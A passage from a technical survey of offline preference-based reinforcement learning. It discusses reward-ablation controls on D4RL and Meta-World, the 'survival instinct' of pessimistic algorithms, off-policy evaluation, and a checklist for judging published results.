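$$\sqrt{T \log\left(1 + \frac{T}{n}\right)} + \sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest probability with which the expert visits any state that it visits at all. For $T = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the bound falls from about 18 with 100 demonstrations to about 2 with 10,000. In simulated control tasks, BRIDGE had lower regret than either imitation alone or online preference learning alone.

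This lets people judge the candidate policies' own behaviour again, and the boundary limits how far those policies can stray into unsafe behaviour. The method recovers less of the missing coverage, because the agent explores only near the demonstrations. The theory also assumes that the experts already follow the best policy. If they share a bad habit, more demonstrations tighten the boundary around that habit and may exclude the policy that would correct it. The method therefore suits stored expert demonstrations better than a mixture of failures and random motion.

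The opposite compromise allows new runs but no new human labels. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reuses preference labels from earlier tasks. Before the new task begins, one network learns to summarise clips from all the earlier tasks in a common form, and a second learns to represent the difference between paired clips. A reward model trains on the summaries. The agent then practises the new task, and an algorithm uses optimal transport to match pairs of its new clips to labelled pairs from the old tasks. Each new pair gets a label from this matching, with less weight if the pair looks unlike anything in the old data.

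PEARL, the earlier transfer method, matched segments between tasks by comparing raw states and actions, so both tasks needed the same number of measurements. PrefO2O has a separate input layer for each task, which lets it transfer preferences between different robots. In tests on two sets of manipulation tasks and one set of locomotion tasks, it matched or beat preference-based methods trained with real human feedback on the new task.

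PrefO2O can recover much of the missing coverage because practice lets the agent visit states that the old recordings lack, but no person judges the new behaviour. Wang and colleagues assume that related tasks share preferences, such as a liking for efficient movements and a stable grip. If every earlier task rewarded holding objects still and the new one is to shake a bottle, labels based on the earlier preferences could favour the wrong clips with high confidence. Having someone compare a few dozen of the practice clips would be a quick way to check.

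## Judging whether the learned reward did the work

A policy can score well on a benchmark even if the reward it was trained on is useless. Shin and colleagues showed this with datasets from D4RL, a public collection that most papers on offline preference learning have used. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero or with the dataset's average reward, then trained policies as usual. On recordings of a half-trained hopping robot, the policy scored 1,193 when trained with the average reward and 1,152 with the true reward. But in the medium maze, using the average reward lowered the score from 135 to 31.

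### Which datasets need a reward

To decide which datasets could test a reward-learning method, Shin and colleagues calculated a degradation percentage:

$$\frac{\max\{G - \max(A, Z, R),\; 0\}}{G - \min(A, Z, R)} \times 100\%$$

$G$ is the score with the true reward, $A$ with the constant and $Z$ with zeros. The paper doesn't define $R$, but it is the same for every dataset of a given robot, so it is probably the score of a random policy. For the medium maze, the result is $(134.6 - 44.8)/(134.6 - 30.5) \approx 86\%$.

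| Recordings | True reward | Constant | Zero | $R$ | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, half-trained policy | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| Hopping, expert policy | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 | 0% |
| Running, half-trained policy | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
| Running, random policy | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 | 20% |
| Merging traffic | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 | 58% |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 | 86% |

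They set the threshold at 20% and kept five of the 17 datasets as the tasks for their experiments on choosing queries. In the medium maze, their five ways of choosing queries led to scores between 44 and 86. On a running dataset with a degradation of 5%, however, all five scored between 94 and 100, so results on that dataset could hardly have distinguished a good method from a bad one.

In the hopping task, episodes end when the robot falls, so a positive constant reward gives a higher return for staying upright longer. This may be why the constant did better than zeros. These figures come from advantage-weighted regression, which copies the recordings when all rewards are zero, because every action then has an advantage of 0 and an imitation weight of $e^0 = 1$.

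The choice of algorithm also matters, because an algorithm that gains little from the true reward will do about as well without it. Shin and colleagues write that trivial rewards often give expert performance on expert data, but the hopping policy trained on expert data with the true reward scored only half as much as the one trained on data from a half-trained policy.

### The survival instinct

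Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain why an agent can learn a task from wrong rewards. Pessimism gives low values to anything the data doesn't cover, so a pessimistic agent tries to stay within the data for the whole episode, a tendency called the *survival instinct*. A dataset has a *positive data bias* if almost every way of staying within it is also a good way of doing the task, and the reward then hardly matters.

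In their grid-world example, an agent has to reach a key and avoid lava. Recorded runs that touched lava stopped immediately, while the others continued to the time limit. An agent that reached the key could stay there, so long recordings tend to end near the key. The researchers trained a pessimistic algorithm on zero rewards, random rewards and the true rewards with their signs reversed. It found the key in all three cases, while plain imitation of the same data failed. The algorithm assigns low value to whatever would have followed an early stop, so it avoids the lava even though no reward marks it as bad.

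Pessimism can outweigh a reversed reward. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the reversed reward gives a hopping robot −0.5 for every step it stays up. Hopping forever has a return of $-0.5/0.01 = -50$. If the robot falls after ten steps into a state that the data doesn't cover, a fully pessimistic algorithm assigns −1 to every step from then on, for a total of about −95, so hopping is still the better choice.

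This depends on how the data treats falls. If a fall counts as the real end of the episode, with a future value of zero, then falling after ten steps is worth about −5, and the robot should fall. Li's group removed these final transitions from the hopping and walking data when they trained on wrong rewards, so their results don't show that episode endings can be handled carelessly.

Their main theorem requires that the data cover the best policy, that the algorithm be sufficiently pessimistic, and that the data have a positive bias for the set of rewards in question. Positive bias means that any policy that stays within the data and does nearly as well as possible under a wrong reward from the set must also perform nearly as well as the best policy under the true reward. Training on any reward in the set then produces a policy that is nearly optimal for the real task and rarely leaves the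 data.

The proof uses the fact that a pessimistic algorithm must do well under every reward that matches the given one on the recorded transitions. One such reward subtracts a large penalty for each step outside the data. The algorithm therefore behaves as if it had an explicit rule against leaving the data.

### Where wrong rewards work

Li's group trained about 16,000 agents to see how common the effect is. They used zero, random and reversed rewards with five algorithms. Two of these, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic, and the others were IQL, Conservative Q-Learning and the Decision Transformer. The data came from 15 D4RL datasets of hopping, walking and running robots, and from 15 Meta-World tasks.

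Wrong rewards worked best where longer recordings also had higher returns, as in most of the hopping and walking data. ATAC and PSPI generally produced good policies on such data, a few of which did better than policies trained on the true reward. IQL, the usual choice in preference learning, sometimes did well too. The reward had little effect on the Decision Transformer, on which DTR builds.

The reward mattered more in the "replay" datasets, which mix the behaviour of many policies, because a policy can stay close to such data and still behave either well or badly. In the running data, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality. Training with wrong rewards on this data usually did no better than imitation.

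The two studies disagree about the hopping replay data. Shin and colleagues got 1,127 with a constant reward and 1,046 with the true reward, while Li's group found that wrong rewards generally did worse. The results probably differ because Shin and colleagues used advantage-weighted regression, which stays closer to imitation than most of the algorithms Li's group used. A dataset may be a fair test with one algorithm and a poor one with another, so the control has to use the same algorithm as the main experiment.

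Li, Misra and colleagues also propose a number for the bias:

$$\frac{J^{*}}{\max\{J^{*} - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{reversed}}),\; 0\}}$$

$J^{*}$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other three are the returns with wrong rewards, all measured by the true reward. If the estimated best return is 100 and the lowest of the three is 80, the bias is 5. If the lowest is 10, the bias is about 1.1. With ATAC, the expert hopping and walking datasets had an infinite bias because even the lowest of the three returns reached the estimated best return.

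### Good for users, awkward for researchers

The survival instinct helps a laboratory that just wants a working robot, because a learned reward always contains errors, and they do less damage if the recordings already point towards good behaviour. The instinct can also make policies safer. Li's group deleted every transition that carried a safety cost from a safety benchmark and ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest. The results were comparable to those of the best specialised methods for each task, and the policies generally incurred low costs, except in tasks that involved circling.

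The same effect confounds comparisons between reward models. If a policy scores 90 with a new reward model and would have scored 88 with every reward set to zero, the reward model contributed very little.

The effect is harmful when the data is biased against what the user wants. Suppose every operator dragged boxes across a table, and the laboratory now wants the arm to lift them. Annotators can prefer the clips with the least dragging, but a pessimistic policy will still drag. Li, Misra and colleagues warn that offline RL can also pick up social biases, such as racial or gender bias, and that relabelling the data with a different reward doesn't easily correct them.

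Varied data gives the policy more behaviour to choose from, which helps when the learned reward is good but can do more damage when it is bad. The usual advice to collect the broadest possible store of experience therefore holds only if the reward is good enough to make use of that breadth.

### Published results that need a second look

Much of the evidence in this field comes from affected datasets. The Preference Transformer, OPPO, DPPO, Hindsight Preference Learning, DTR and STAR all have published scores for the hopping and walking datasets that Kim's group labelled. *Binary Reward Labeling* (2024) also takes its comparisons from D4RL, with scripted labels. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt observe that every method generally gets close to expert performance on the expert datasets.

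Papers often report that a learned reward performed as well as the true one. On these datasets, that is weak evidence that the learned reward helped, because a constant reward might have performed as well too. The survival instinct may also explain two odd results from earlier sections. Rewards that had almost no correlation with the true one produced good hopping policies, and human labels that mostly contradicted the true reward produced good pen-turning policies.

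The scores are still somewhat informative, particularly on the replay data, where the reward matters more. But a lead of three or four points on these datasets isn't a good reason to choose one reward model over another.

Some experiments are much harder to explain this way. Shin's point robot learned to circle in either direction from the same recordings, so the labels must have caused the difference in behaviour. Any laboratory can run the same check by reversing its preference labels and retraining. If the new policy behaves much like the old one, the labels had little influence.

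### Datasets built to need a reward

Choi and colleagues built new datasets to test LiRE, their ranked-list method. For each of eight Meta-World tasks, they trained agents online and saved everything the agents did until the success rate reached about 50%, so the recordings contain many failures as well as successes. Choi and colleagues then trained IQL with the true reward and with the three wrong rewards from Li's study. The average success rate was 86% with the true reward, 10% with zero rewards, 9% with random rewards and 0.3% with reversed rewards.

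The next table sets the zero-reward control beside the policies trained on 500 scripted labels.

| Task | True reward | Zero reward | Ordinary reward model | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 88% | 12% | 10% | 67% |
| Pressing a button behind a wall | 56% | 2% | 0% | 79% |
| Closing a box | 93% | 1% | 10% | 52% |
| Turning a dial | 75% | 16% | 50% | 79% |
| Sweeping | 98% | 0% | 80% | 78% |
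| Sweeping into a hole | 79% | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| Opening a drawer | 100% | 26% | 98% | 99% |
| Pulling a lever | 98% | 1% | 51% | 96% |

In three of the eight tasks, the ordinary reward model did no better than a control that set every reward to zero. Without that control, the 25% success rate in the sixth row would look like partial learning.

Part of the problem was that the ordinary model had too little training. When Choi and colleagues trained the reward models for 5,000 passes over the labels instead of 300, the ordinary model's average rose from 40% to 57%, while LiRE's rose from 75% to 81%. LiRE's lead therefore shrank from 34 points to about 24. A new method can look better than it is if researchers haven't tuned the old one. LiRE's second average is approximate because the longer-training table gives it identical figures for the two button tasks, which may be a copying error.

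They also built datasets from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies. On the humanoid walking task, LiRE scored 104 and the true reward 251, so LiRE seems to reach 41% of the possible performance. But zeros scored 60. A fairer measure is the share of the gap that the learned reward closed:

$$\frac{J_{\text{learned}} - J_{\text{zero}}}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{zero}}} = \frac{104 - 60}{251 - 60} \approx 23\%$$

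For the two-legged walker, the share is 97%.

Later researchers have adopted this approach. Kang and Oh chose Choi's datasets for APPO because random or constant rewards fail on them. In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested FB-PbRL mainly on data recorded by an exploration program, to avoid the survival instinct. An agent can stay within exploration data in many ways without accomplishing anything, so its success depends more on the reward.

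A simulator's name doesn't show whether a test is valid. Li's group also used Meta-World, but their recordings came from a competent script with added noise, and agents trained on wrong rewards often matched or beat those trained by imitation. Choi's recordings from the same simulator led to the opposite result.

### What a laboratory can measure without a rollout

All these controls require the true reward and a simulator to score the finished policies. A laboratory with a new task and a fixed store of experience has neither, so it can use only indirect measures.

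The simplest test is the reward model's accuracy on preference labels it hasn't seen. This shows whether the model can predict people's judgements of recorded clips, but not how the new policy will behave or whether the reward's zero point suits the task.

The laboratory can also check whether the reward model correctly ranks recordings of known quality. This can catch a reward that is nearly constant or that is too high for harmless-looking failures. But the check requires someone to know the correct ranking already, and a model that ranks whole runs correctly may still overrate one step that a policy can repeat.

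*Off-policy evaluation* comes closer to the real question by using recordings of other policies to estimate how a new policy would perform. One approach weights each recorded run by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the policy that recorded it. Each weight is the product of the probability ratios at every step, so weights can quickly become extreme. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely to take each action in a 100-step run, the run's weight is $1.1^{100} \approx 14{,}000$, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate.

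In *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) analyse a method that avoids these weights and works backwards from the end of the task.

1. A network learns a reward from preferences between pairs of single steps. Annotators can also choose a fixed reference step, whose reward is zero by definition, so the labels settle the zero point.
2. For the last step of the task, a second network learns the value of each action, which is just its learned reward.
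3. For each earlier step $h$, the network learns to predict the target below, where $\pi$ is the policy under evaluation.
4. The average first-step value, over the starting states and the policy's own first actions, is the estimate.

$$y = \hat r_h(s,a) + \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \hat Q_{h+1}(s',a')$$

Suppose placing a block in the last step has a learned reward of 0.9, waiting has 0.2, and the policy places the block 80% of the time. The last step is then worth $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$. If an earlier grasp has a reward of 0.1 and always leads to this step, its value is 0.86. The calculation uses the policy's real probabilities and never searches for the best action, so it is less likely than Q-learning to pick out inflated values.

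Without constants and logarithms, the expected error is at most

$$H\kappa_1\, \epsilon_{\text{transitions}} + H(\kappa_1 + \kappa_2)\, \epsilon_{\text{labels}}$$

$H$ is the number of steps. The first $\epsilon$ shrinks as the store grows, and the second shrinks as people label more pairs. $\kappa_1$ measures how far the policy's behaviour is from the recorded transitions, and $\kappa_2$ measures how far it is from the labelled steps. With no mismatch, each equals $H$. If a ten-step policy always takes branches that appear in only 5% of the data, each can reach $10 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 45$ instead of 10. Helpfully, the two mismatches add instead of multiplying. If the reward is a simpler function than the values, fairly few labels can be enough.

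The theorem assumes smooth rewards and a value network suited to the problem. It also assumes comparisons of single steps, whereas most labels in this field compare clips. The main practical difficulty is that the estimate measures the learned reward, so a policy that exploits an error in the reward model gets a high estimate if the evaluation uses the same model.

A laboratory can reduce this problem by setting aside some labels, fitting a second reward model to them, and using that model only for evaluation. The second model will still share any consistent bias in the annotators' judgements, and neither model is reliable for states that nobody recorded. Off-policy evaluation is therefore better for rejecting bad candidate policies than for confirming that one is good.

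### Watching the trained policies

Once rollouts are possible, people can compare the policies directly. This is the most natural test for behaviour with no built-in score, and it avoids the mismatch between human judgements and a benchmark's reward.

The judges should see the policies in random order, from the same starting positions, without knowing which is which. Ideally, they are not the people who supplied the training labels, since those people would favor the same habits they favored when labeling. The comparison should also include an imitation policy and a policy trained with every reward set to zero. In 40 comparisons without ties, a policy has to win at least 27 for significance at the usual 5% level, so a 24–16 result is compatible with two equally good policies.

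Trials on a real robot include friction, camera noise and worn parts, which a simulator may leave out. They are also slow, and results from as few trials as DeepMind ran can be uncertain. Reliably telling a 60% success rate from an 80% one takes about 80 trials of each policy. Alternating between the policies helps, because a change in lighting or a loose gripper then affects both. Evaluators should fix the definition of success before the first trial.

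A good baseline can make up for a small number of trials. In *SARM*'s shirt-folding experiment, plain imitation of the recordings almost always failed, so 12 trials per policy were enough to show that imitation alone couldn't explain the result.

### A checklist for published claims

| What to check | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Scores with zero, random and reversed rewards, using the same algorithm and data | They show how much the policy owes to the recordings |
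| A behaviour-cloning baseline, meaning plain imitation | The learned reward should at least improve on copying |
| Human labels | A method may suit a script's consistent answers and fail with people's |
| The label budget, including labels for tuning and testing | A method that needs 50,000 answers may be impractical |
| The number of training runs, and whether each retrains the reward model | One lucky reward model can make every policy trained on it look good |
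| Whether any method could ask for extra labels | Methods with a fixed set of labels are then at a disadvantage |
| How the researchers chose the checkpoint | Picking the best one usually takes rollouts |

Extra labels don't always favour the new method. When Yang's group tested FB-PbRL against OPRL and CLARIFY, they let those two methods query additional labels from the stored data, which makes FB-PbRL's lead more convincing.

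Checkpoint choice can have a large effect. *SR-Reward* (2025), a paper on rewards learned without preferences, describes testing the policy with 25 rollouts every 10,000 steps and keeping the checkpoint with the highest average return. This kind of selection is common, but it isn't possible offline, and it favours lucky scores. If 100 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50% and each is tested with 25 rollouts, the best will appear to succeed about 75% of the time. Choi and colleagues instead averaged the last five policies of each run, which requires no selection.

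SARA, the method that rewards behaviour for resembling the preferred clips, is a useful case for the checklist because its main claim is about wrong labels. Rajaram and colleagues used a fixed set of 100 to 500 human-labelled pairs per dataset, so no method could obtain more labels, and they trained each policy eight times. They cite an estimate that real error rates are between 5% and 38%, so the 20% of labels they flipped in one test is a realistic error rate. In that test, SARA's average barely changed, while some competing methods lost up to 73% on individual datasets.

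The paper reports that SARA's advantage over every baseline is statistically significant, with $p < 0.01$ across 24 combinations of dataset and error rate. But these combinations come from only six datasets, and results on the same dataset at different error rates are related. With six independent comparisons, the two-sided $p$ would be 0.03 even if SARA won all six, so the reported $p$ probably overstates the certainty.

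The datasets are a bigger concern. Four contain hopping or walking, and the other two come from a kitchen task for which only one of three datasets passed Shin's test. SARA's policy scores are therefore weak evidence that the learned reward helped, unless they are clearly higher than the scores from imitation and from training with zero rewards on the same recordings.

The stronger evidence is that, at every error rate, SARA's rewards correlated better with the benchmark's true reward than the other reward-learning methods' rewards did. This measures the reward directly, so the survival instinct can't inflate it. The measure is imperfect because the annotators may have wanted something slightly different from what the benchmark rewards. Overall, there is good evidence that SARA's rewards withstand random label errors, and weaker evidence that they lead to better policies.
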